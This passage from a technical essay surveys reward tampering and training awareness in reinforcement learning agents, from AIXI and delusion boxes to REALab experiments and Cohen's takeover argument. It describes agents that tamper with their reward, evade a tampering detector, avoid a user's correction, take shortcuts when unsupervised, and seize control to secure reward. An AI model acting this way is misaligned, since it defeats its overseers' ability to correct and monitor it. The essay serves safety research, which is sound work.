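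$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. *U* is an idealised computer that runs *q* on AIXI's actions. The last sum covers every program that reproduces the record so far and then produces the future percepts under consideration. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final cycle *m*. The alternating sums and maxima average over what AIXI might perceive next and assume it will respond to each percept with its best action. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments that fit its experience, with simpler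 environments counting for more.

Suppose only two programs fit the record, one of 20 bits and one of 23. The shorter one gets 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If pulling a lever brings a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, the expected reward of a pull is about 0.89. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that no longer reproduce the record, so if it pulls the lever and receives 0, the shorter program drops out of the sum.

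Reward therefore appears both inside the brackets, as the quantity to maximise, and in the record, as evidence about which program is running, much as a win in a bandit is evidence about the arm that was pulled.

No computer can carry out this calculation. Hutter calls this the model's major drawback and proposes a version with limits on running time and program length. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Researchers still use AIXI as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, treats the theory behind AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

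The formula contains no information about where reward comes from. Some programs merely output a sequence of numbers, while others simulate a world in which a person types a number and a cable carries it to AIXI. If programs of the second kind fit the record best, AIXI has a model of its reward channel and can predict what reward it would receive after seizing the keyboard. The bracketed sum in the formula includes that reward like any other.

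### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau illustrated this problem in 2011 with a delusion box. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a box that a highly capable agent builds around itself and its reward function, the program that computes its reward. The agent then controls everything the reward function receives as input. If the function rewards a certain picture, the agent can supply that picture whatever is happening outside the box.

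Everitt and colleagues give a small gridworld example in which an agent gets reward for diamonds in a goal area. The agent and its reward function share a camera that covers only four squares. Each time the agent steps on a special tile, a fake diamond is added to the camera's view and stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by visiting the tile four times and then walking to the goal area, where the camera shows four diamonds.

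An agent that deceives its reward function by tampering with a camera they share also corrupts its own observations. It may need accurate observations to keep getting reward, which gives it some reason not to tamper. That reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its camera image. An agent that has taped four diamonds to its lens has a record of doing so, so its estimate of the number of real diamonds should not rise. Everitt and colleagues accept this solution provided that the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent might enter a belief state that the function wrongly treats as success.

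### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt and co-authors (2017) model the faulty reward channel mathematically. They distinguish the true reward, by which the designers judge the agent, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function converts the true reward into the observed reward, and its effect can depend on the state of the world.

If the corruption function can be anything, no agent can learn the task. Suppose an agent observes a reward of 1 in each of two rooms. In one world, the first room is good and a broken sensor makes the second look good. In another, the reverse is true. Both worlds produce identical data, so even a perfect reasoner with unlimited experience cannot tell which room to choose.

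This changes if the agent can receive feedback about a state from elsewhere. If the broken sensor only affects readings taken inside the second room, the agent can learn the truth about that room from a report it receives in the first. Researchers call such feedback decoupled because it concerns a different state from the one in which the agent receives it.

### Causal diagrams and a gridworld

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has a motive to tamper. A diagram shows the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. Solid arrows mark possible causal influence, and dotted arrows mark what the agent can observe when it decides. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. This requires a path of arrows from one of its decisions through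 the event to a reward. If there is no such path, the agent has no such goal, but it may also lack the goal when a path exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, an action affects the reward by changing the state of the world. If the reward function is a program in the world that the agent can alter, an action can also affect the reward by changing that program.

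The example that Everitt and colleagues follow through their analysis is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds in the goal area. At each step the agent receives

$$R = \Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

By mistake, the rock parameter starts at +1 and the diamond parameter at −1. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both. Each parameter also has a tile on the grid that flips its sign when the agent steps on it. Going around the user and stepping on the tiles both count as tampering.

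Suppose the agent has time to bring in one rock and one diamond. With the faulty settings, bringing in only the rock gives a reward of 1 per step, and adding the diamond reduces the reward to 0. After the user's correction, bringing in only the diamond gives 1. If both parameters are +1, the two objects together give 2. A standard agent, which maximises the reward it will observe, therefore sets both parameters to +1 and collects both objects.

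Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a remedy in 2007, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. The agent evaluates every predicted future with its current reward function. It no longer has an incentive to flip the diamond parameter, because the current function assigns 1 − 1 = 0 to a future with both objects and 1 to a future with only the rock.

This remedy can give the agent a reason to avoid correction, because its later decisions will follow whichever reward function is in place by then. An agent that accounts for this predicts that meeting the user would lead it to bring in the diamond, which its current function values at −1, so it goes around the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores this plans as if it would always collect rocks, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects its reward function on the way, and it then collects diamonds.

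The table adds two designs in which the reward function is something the agent has to find out and cannot influence.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward it will observe | Sets both parameters to +1, collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, anticipates changes to its later choices | Future states as its present function values them | Avoids the user and the tiles, collects rocks |
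| Current function, ignores such changes | The same, as if its choices would always follow the present function | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | What the user actually wants, which it must infer | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The reward function that would have resulted from a harmless fixed policy, here walking to the user and staying there | Predicts the correction, collects diamonds |

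These results rest on assumptions that a real system might violate. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the function, the agent might want to change it in order to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues also define an RL agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal, which is the second of the two meanings Wei Dai distinguished. They do not address whether a trained network optimises the reward that trained it. Their diagrams show what follows if an agent maximises reward, so we cannot use them to determine whether MEDAL or a language model does so.

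### Would an advanced agent take over its reward channel?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with its reward channel. Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. This removes the difficulty of defining a good goal. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent's past then fits two hypotheses equally well, the distal hypothesis that the reward equals the number on the box and the proximal hypothesis that it equals the number in the camera's image. An agent that maximises the number on the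 box will improve the world, while one that maximises the number in the image only needs to control the camera's view.

The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
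5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some strategy would give it secure control of the reward process.
6. It can beat weaker opponents in any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent will run a test such as holding a number written on paper in front of the camera. If the reward matches that number, the distal hypothesis is wrong. Evidence can only count against the distal hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the agent suspects people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, no observation can refute this.

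The third assumption can be expressed in AIXI's terms as a difference in program length. Suppose the agent has a million steps left, earns 0.6 per step by honest work, and could earn 1 per step by covering the camera if the proximal hypothesis is true. Testing that hypothesis means giving up one step's reward, 0.6, for a possible gain of 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400,000, so the test is worthwhile if the hypothesis has a probability above about one in 670,000. AIXI would run the test even if the program for that hypothesis were 19 bits longer. If it were 50 bits longer, the probability would be below one in 10¹⁵ and the test would not be worthwhile. Cohen thinks the second case applies to a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates the game.

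The same calculation shows why a short planning horizon helps. With five steps left, including the one for the test, the agent could gain only 1.6 points, so the test would be worth running only if the proximal hypothesis had a probability above 0.375.

The last two assumptions are needed to get from cheating with a sheet of paper to a disaster. In the interview, Cohen reasons that people would switch off an agent they caught cheating, so small-scale cheating is a poor way to secure long-term reward. The agent does better by removing everyone's ability to interfere, then spending all available resources on reducing the remaining risk. It would still use energy to raise the chance of permanent maximum reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, while humans would want some of that energy to grow food. In a popular article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an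 agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

One interviewer objected that an agent could more easily edit its own memory than take over the world. Cohen replied that this would not remove the risk of a shutdown, so the agent would still need to control its surroundings. The interviewers also suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that rewards received while it was covered do not count. Cohen answered that the proximal hypothesis would survive in a slightly longer form, as "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the cancel button". But Cohen thought that enough such exceptions might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and wanted researchers to study this.

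Cohen thinks using other advanced agents as guards would not help, because the guards would have the same motive and could accept an offer of maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about several other remedies, including short horizons, risk aversion, imitating humans and inferring goals from human behaviour. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless designers take special measures.

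The interviewers also asked Cohen about Turner's objection that a trained system need not aim for reward. Cohen replied that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to learn what counts as success in each one from something it observes, and that the agent could interfere with that observation. Cohen also found it implausible that a system could outperform every human at getting reward without trying to get it.

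The first reply works well for agents like RL², which must use their reward to learn a new task. But an agent can use a game's score to learn what to do and then pursue that goal, without ever considering that the score itself might be the goal. The third assumption concerns whether it considers this, which depends heavily on outer learning. If training leaves a hypothesis with zero probability, it stays at zero, as with MEDAL-ADR's trust in its partners. If an agent could never alter its score during training, nothing in that training favoured testing the proximal hypothesis. The third assumption is therefore the weakest when the argument is extended from AIXI, whose prior is fixed by program length, to a trained network, whose prior is unknown.

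### Predicting reward without modelling its source

Cohen's agent has hypotheses about where its reward comes from, whereas many practical agents only predict the reward's value. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains that in model-based reinforcement learning, the agent's predictions include its immediate rewards.

DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without a copy of the rules, learns to predict its rewards. One network converts recent screens or board positions into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. MuZero applies the second network repeatedly to search through possible moves. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predicted rewards closer to the actual ones. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learns to predict rewards, and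 trains its policy on sequences that its model generates.

In Breakout, such a model only has to learn that a reward of 1 follows when the ball hits a brick. It doesn't need to represent the emulator, the variable that stores the reward, or the line of code that clips it. The reward is the label the model is trained to predict, as in UNREAL's reward prediction.

If a programmer set every reward to zero, MuZero with frozen weights would still predict a reward of 1 for each brick, whereas an agent that models its reward channel would predict 0 as soon as it learned of the change, even before breaking any bricks.

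A network that predicts reward could still learn to represent the channel if the agent could see the channel vary during training. In Breakout, the distal and proximal hypotheses always predict the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other. Their predictions differ only when something visible interferes with the delivery of reward.

### REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020), a paper from DeepMind, describes a simulated three-dimensional world without the separate reward channel that standard simulators provide. Every reward has to pass through a register, an object that the agent can push, carry or throw.

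The usual register is a pair of blocks, and the stored number is the distance between them along one axis. To send a reward of 1, the program places the second block one unit from the first block's original position. If the agent has moved the first block 50 units in the opposite direction, the reading is 51 instead of 1, and every later reading is also 50 too high. Moving the second block corrupts only the next reading, because the program then puts it back.

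The main task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large one, worth 10, lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers judge each agent by its true score, which the agent never sees. They count an episode as tampering if the value read from the register ever differs from the value written by more than 10.

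Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several agents on this task. Most used the network of R2D2, an Atari agent with memory. The standard agent learned from the reward as the blocks displayed it. Others learned from approval, a rating of a single action that already accounts for its long-term consequences, so an approval agent maximises only its next rating. A network trained on the true reward gave the ratings in place of a human supervisor.

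Even an approval agent has a reason to tamper if moving a block raises its next rating. In decoupled approval, Uesato and colleagues' solution, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and the update applies only to the action it asked about.

Suppose the supervisor rates gathering apples 1 and pushing a block 0, and that a push adds 100 to whatever rating arrives. An ordinary approval agent gets 1 for gathering and 100 for pushing, so it learns to push. Now suppose a decoupled agent pushes half the time. Pushing adds an average of 50 to the ratings of both actions, so gathering gets 51 and pushing gets 50, and gathering still has the higher average. The method depends on the push distorting all ratings by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge is not true of many realistic kinds of tampering.

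| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, reward read from blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

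The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The returns it observed were about 300 times as large as those of the agent with the secure channel. The ordinary approval agents gathered apples until their route took them past a block, and then picked it up.

The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering. It ended the episode whenever its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50 per cent. On a standard agent that had not been used in its training, it caught every episode that involved tampering. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and evaded the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

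The results are averages over two training runs, and the tampering rate for standard agents varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. That is too much variation to conclude that the detector made tampering more common, but the gap between 78 and 6 per cent is far larger than the variation. The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6 per cent must have been accidental.

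REALab shows that ordinary deep reinforcement learning produces tampering when tampering is possible during training and yields high reward, but not that the agent modelled what the blocks were. Whenever the agent carried a block, the training signal strengthened that behaviour, just as it strengthened "left" in the DQN example. An agent can learn to walk to a block and carry it without modelling the block as a store of reward. The agent also received the reading as an input, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent used it.

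Changing the type of register after training could help show whether an agent is pursuing the register's reading or acting from habit. Kumar and colleagues also built registers that store a value in a block's orientation. If a trained agent met one of these for the first time, saw that turning the block changed the reading, and turned it to the most favourable angle, that would be evidence that it was pursuing the reading. An agent acting only from habit would carry the block away as before.

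### Reward as evidence

In all these cases, the agent tampers because it maximises the number it receives. The direct-learning agent in the gridworld instead treats the user's corrections as evidence about a hidden goal, and values them only for what they reveal about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a design of this kind. The agent tries to maximise a person's true reward function, which only the person knows, and infers it from what the person does.

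In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) applies a similar idea to natural minds, comparing reward signals to the light that reaches the eye. The light provides information about how far away an object is, but we perceive the distance and not the light. In the same way, the reward signal is evidence of a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to maximise. In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ determines basic value, and the agent updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule after each signal.

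Such an agent gains nothing from holding up the sheet of paper. Suppose it thinks diamonds and rocks are equally likely to be what the user wants. It delivers a diamond and the camera shows 1, which would happen with probability 0.9 if the user wants diamonds and 0.1 if the user wants rocks. Its probability that the user wants diamonds rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent then holds up a paper with a 1 on it, the camera will show 1 whichever the user wants, so the probability stays at 0.9. The agent has learned nothing and delivered no more diamonds, whereas AIXI would have added a point to its total reward.

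De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind does not wirehead (directly stimulate its own reward signal), because doing so would create misleading evidence about its own goal.

The protection depends on the agent having likelihoods that treat a reading taken through the paper as worthless. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when basic value lies in healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar. Everitt and colleagues point out that an artificial agent never observes the true reward, so it cannot learn from its own data how the evidence relates to that reward, and the designer has to specify this. The usual assumption, that people act more or less rationally in their own interest, does not cover evidence that the agent has tampered with. An agent that seeks evidence about the true reward may also want more than people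 would like to give, and might, for example, forcefully question the user.

Cohen's argument and the evidential view therefore differ over which hypotheses the agent considers. An agent that gives real weight to the hypothesis that its goal is the signal itself can't rule that hypothesis out by observation. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by excluding the hypothesis from the start, which is the kind of strong bias that Cohen's third assumption rules out. Programmers can build that bias into an agent with an explicit prior, but they don't write a trained network's prior by hand.

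### Modelling reward without being trained

Agents that maximise reward by definition, such as AIXI, have no training process, whereas every DQN, PPO and RL² agent does. AIXI has no weights, and it uses the same formula in every cycle to convert its growing record into an action. Its rewards change what it predicts, and therefore what it does, but no outside algorithm uses them to change how it chooses. Even if AIXI had a perfect model of the keyboard, the cable and the person typing, it would be mistaken if it believed that its rewards were training it as PPO trains a network.

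This is partly because the theory places AIXI outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei pokes the universe from outside to see what happens, while Emmy is a part of the universe that she is trying to understand. AIXI is in Alexei's position. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, note that real agents rarely are, and add a term for the ways in which the world can change the agent's policy:

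$$\pi_{t+1} = f(\pi_t,\, s_t,\, a_t)$$

Here π is the policy, *s* the state of the world and *a* the action. An agent may or may not account for this equation when it plans. The reward it receives is part of its percept, which has a separate equation, so an agent can model one process without modeling the other.

In the gridworld, the standard agent predicts how the parameter tiles affect its reward and exploits them, and its plan does not depend on any change in how it chooses. The agent that goes around the user does so because it predicts that the user's correction would change its later choices. Of all the agents in these theories, it comes closest to training awareness, which means that an agent has and uses the information that its behaviour feeds a process that will change it. It evaluates the future with its current reward function, so it avoids the user without expecting a higher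 reading from its reward channel. Modelling a reward channel is therefore different from knowing that one is being trained. AIXI, for example, models its reward channel but is not trained.

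## Does observing reward amount to awareness of being trained?

Training awareness combines four pieces of information, and an agent could have some of them without the others:

- something scores outcomes;
- a process exists that will change the agent;
- the agent's own behaviour feeds that process;
- the present episode is one that counts.

An RL² agent receives its last reward as an input at every step, so it clearly has information about scoring. It is less obvious whether it is also aware of being trained.

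The agent must also use the information. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a broader skill, situational awareness, which includes knowing which algorithms and data people probably used to train the system. They treat it as a matter of degree, testable through behaviour, and count only knowledge that the system uses when choosing actions. The table applies the same standard to four agents.

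| Agent | Something scores outcomes | A process will change the agent | Its behaviour feeds that process | The present episode counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Only as a prediction of return | No | No | No |
| PPO | Only as the critic's prediction of return | No | No | No |
| RL² | Yes, from the reward input | No | No | Only in variants with free episodes |
| AIXI | Yes, and it can model the source | No such process exists | No such process exists | Every cycle up to the last adds to its total |

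The gridworld agent that walks around the user to avoid a correction would get a "yes" in the two middle columns, but only because its designers made it predict its own later choices when planning.

### The frozen-weights argument

Suppose two identical copies of a trained RL² agent play the same bandit with the same random numbers. After the trial, the learning algorithm will use the first copy's rewards to update its weights, but researchers have switched the algorithm off for the second copy. Both copies have the same weights until the trial ends and receive the same states, actions, rewards and termination flags, so they make the same pulls and finish with the same hidden state. Analysis of that state therefore could not reveal which copy will be updated.

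An agent can observe reward without any input that indicates whether it is being trained. The network of Wang and colleagues, for example, receives no input from the algorithm that tunes its weights. Newer systems have the same design. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes a transformer whose parameters are not updated after deployment, but which still observes a reward after each action and adds it to its context.

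Even during training, the weights usually stay constant within a trial. For bandits, Duan and colleagues used batches of 250,000 steps, so with ten pulls per trial, the agent played 25,000 trials between updates. They also cleared the hidden state after each trial, so the agent could not remember how it had behaved before an update.

In Wang and colleagues' version of Harlow's picture experiment, by contrast, trials lasted up to 3,600 steps and the algorithm computed updates from stretches of 100 steps, so the weights could change about 35 times while the hidden state persisted. In principle, such a network could detect a mismatch between its memory and its current weights. But each update is small, and detecting the mismatch would not have helped the agent find the rewarded picture.

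The other half of the argument concerns what training selects for, which in RL² is high reward over a single trial. If the network had an extra input that was 1 in training and 0 in deployment, a policy that misbehaves at 0 would earn exactly as much in training as one that doesn't, because the input would never be 0. Training would give the agent no reason to learn the distinction, but it would not remove a bad response to 0 either. The argument therefore implies that the agent won't learn to recognise deployment, but not that it will behave well there.

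Agents do learn such distinctions when they affect reward in training. In one environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that brings a penalty only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is there in a random half of the episodes, and the observation shows whether it is. A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models trained in this environment also settle on the shortcut.

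Neither A2C nor Rainbow takes reward as an input, yet a visible cue and a difference in reward were enough for them to learn to behave differently when unsupervised. The cue indicated whether the penalty applied, not whether the agent was being trained, since the unsupervised episodes also updated the weights. An episode that is not used for an update does not affect the weights, so training cannot directly reward an agent for behaving differently when it is not being trained. If an agent does behave differently then, the difference must come from how it generalises.

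Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them and to stop an unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended. The example doesn't contradict the argument, because evolution also acted on the organisms outside the evaluation, where the unwanted behaviour gave them an advantage.

### Episodes that are free

In some versions of RL², the agent does benefit from knowing which episodes count. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes E-RL², in which the outer learning treats all rewards from the first few episodes of a trial as zero. This encourages the agent to explore before its rewards count.

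Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.8, and a second arm gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, with equal probability. The agent has two pulls. If both count, pulling the safe arm twice earns 1.6. Trying the other arm first earns 1.4 on average: 0.5 from the first pull and 0.9 from then pulling the better arm. If the first pull doesn't count, trying the unknown arm first is better, because the second pull then earns 0.9 on average instead of 0.8. An agent trained on both versions, with a cue for which one it is playing, would learn to use the cue.

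This agent has information about which rewards count toward its score, which is narrower than knowing which episodes are used in an update. The free pulls also affect the update, because the learning algorithm credits them with the rewards that follow.

Agents can also ignore information of this kind. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent observes information about the trial it is in, but its developers, quoted in the tutorial, found that it doesn't adjust its behaviour in response.

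### Reward as a sign of training

The frozen-weights argument assumes that the agent receives the same inputs in deployment as in training, which isn't always true. The tutorial gives the example of a company that trains a robot chef in laboratory kitchens, where expensive sensors detect scratched counters and water damage. The sensors provide the reward, but the company can't install them in every customer's home. If the robot's network received this reward as an input, the presence or absence of a reading would indicate whether the robot was in the laboratory or a home.

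Many methods for this setting remove the reward from the inner learning. In *NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019), an agent adapts to a changed environment by observing the results of its actions, with no reward signal. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers tasks that differ in their dynamics and provide no reward at test time. Both methods are designed for adaptation without reward, but they also prevent the agent from using the reward input to tell the two phases apart.

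In unsupervised meta-RL, as *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the agent trains without task rewards and encounters them only at test time. In that setting, observing a task reward would indicate deployment. Whether a reward input indicates training therefore depends on how engineers have set up training and deployment.

The difference between training and test inputs can be subtler than a missing number. Some agents, such as the Decision Transformer, take in the return-to-go, the total reward still to come. In training, the program computes it from a completed recording, so it always reaches zero at the end. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the true figure is unavailable at test time, so programs estimate it and update the estimate with each observed reward. If the estimate starts at 10 and the agent collects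 7, the input ends at 3, which never happens in training.

Such a cue helps only an agent that can interpret it. An RL² agent that has always received its reward has never encountered a missing one. If the program supplies zeros instead, a bandit player will keep changing arms, as it does when its reward input breaks. It does so because it draws a false conclusion about the arms, although the behavior can look like a response to deployment. To conclude that training is over, the agent would need to know how people usually train and deploy such systems. A language model might have learned this from text, but a bandit player has had no way to learn it.

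Engineers can weaken the cue by hiding the reward in some training trials. Suppose an observer thinks training and deployment are equally likely and knows that rewards never appear in deployment. If the reward is always visible in training, a blank reward input means the observer is certainly in deployment. If engineers hide the reward in half of the training trials, the probability of being in training given a blank input is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one third. A visible reward still proves that the observer is in training, so engineers can eliminate the cue only by removing the input or keeping it in both phases.

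### Rewards in later episodes

The claim that training selects only for reward within a trial also depends on the training scheme. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes an environment in which an action can raise the agent's reward in the next episode. Hubinger suggested measuring how much agents use this action, first with ordinary training and then with population-based training, which trains many copies at once and replaces the worst with copies of the best.

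A commenter on the proposal described an extreme case in which the program randomises all of an agent's weights whenever the agent fails an episode's goal, and otherwise leaves them alone. After enough time, the surviving agent will probably be one that also achieves its goals in future episodes. The commenter later added that this need not hold for other learning algorithms, such as gradient descent.

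Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran an experiment of this type. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it weren't there. Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

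Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates receives an average reward of 0 per step, while one that always defects receives −1/2. Krueger and colleagues intended the agent to defect, and set the discount factor to zero so that the learning algorithm optimised only the immediate reward.

The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, and it took neither the reward nor the previous action as input, nor anything else. With ordinary training, the agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which scored each agent on its reward at the last step of every interval and replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

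This scheme favours cooperation partly because it operates over longer periods than the inner algorithm. When Krueger and colleagues replaced it with an outer learner that maximised the summed reward of each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents, all cooperating and earning 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the algorithm copies it over another agent. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. One step later, both earn −1/2 because they defected on the previous step. The cooperators still earn 0, so the algorithm starts replacing the defectors with copies of cooperators.

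With Q-learning and no outer learner, the agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although it too considered only the immediate reward. Whenever it switched to defecting, the first defection earned a reward of 1/2 and the later ones −1/2, so the estimated value of defecting fell again before defection could become its usual choice. This happened only with a specially chosen starting point that included one artificial memory of a bad defection. Without that starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

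Krueger and colleagues' remedy, called context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another agent benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten agents and one-step intervals, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The remedy failed in a simulated news service. The system learned to predict which article a user would click, and each recommendation changed the users' interests and their loyalty to the service. In 20 runs with 20 learners each, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also shifted the interests and mix of users faster. It caused more shift than ordinary training only among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy.

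These experiments show that agents can be selected for reward beyond the current episode, but they are not evidence of training awareness. The cooperating agent consisted of one number and could not hold any information about its situation. The outer learner had selected a number that led to more reward over time.

They do show when information about training would become useful. The population-based scheme scored only the last step of each interval, where steady cooperation earned 0. An agent that cooperated on the second-last step and defected on the last would have earned 1/2, but it would have needed to know its position in the interval. An RL² agent whose memory lasted the whole interval could learn to count the steps. Its hidden state would then contain part of the program's schedule for choosing which agents to copy.

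### Weight changes as memory

Gwern also raises a more speculative exception in the dispute with Turner over the bandit whose arms swap. A network without memory that kept training through enough swaps might learn to use its own weight changes as a memory. Its weights could settle at a point where a certain number of updates after a swap reliably flips its choice. Gwern compares this to MAML, a method that trains a network's starting weights so that a few updates adapt it to a new task.

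The one-weight policy from that bandit needed about 1,350 pulls to lose its old preference. If a second weight *w* multiplies the first weight θ, the probability of pulling left becomes 1/(1 + e^(−*w*θ)). Each update to θ is *w* times as large, and each change in θ has *w* times the effect, so the preference moves *w*² times as fast. With *w* fixed at 10, the policy needs only about 14 pulls. Such a network could track the swaps without a hidden state, as long as updates continued.

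Ordinary policy-gradient training does not increase *w* to speed up later learning, because it adjusts each weight according to its effect on current reward. A scheme that compares agents over many swaps, such as population-based training, could favour a larger *w*.

Unlike an RL² agent, this network would stop tracking the swaps if someone froze its weights. Its weights would be adapted to the update rule, and so would contain a kind of information about its training. But on each pull it would act on its current weights and could not take the coming update into account when choosing an action.

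### Is learning within a trial a kind of awareness?

One might object that an RL² agent already has some awareness of learning, since its behaviour improves as it receives reward. It even acts as if it anticipates the improvement. In the eleven-armed bandit, for example, the agent gives up reward for information, which makes sense only if its later choices will depend on what it finds out.

The hidden state, however, encodes a belief about the current task. The tutorial defines the ideal belief as a probability distribution over the rules that determine rewards and how the environment changes. Weight updates work the same way in every task an RL² agent trains on, so its belief does not include them.

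Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, studied what the hidden state needs to contain. In a bandit with two arms, where each pull either wins or loses, an ideal player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each arm. After 20 pulls, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories, but only 1,771 sets of these four counts. Trained LSTM agents played almost exactly like the ideal player, and the researchers could translate the agents' hidden states into these counts. As in the experiments of Kuo and colleagues, the hidden states probably also keep distinctions that the ideal player ignores.

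Those extra distinctions leave room for other information, but that information may not last. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained recurrent agents on mazes and video games in RL²-style trials. Once an agent had worked out its task, its hidden state settled into a loop that repeated with each episode, and different behaviours had different loops. After a disturbance, the hidden state soon returned to its loop. Incidental information about training conditions would probably fade in the same way, unless it affected what the agent took its task to be.

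The anticipation in the eleven-armed bandit therefore concerns only inner learning. An agent could model inner learning perfectly and still have no information about outer learning.

### How to detect training awareness

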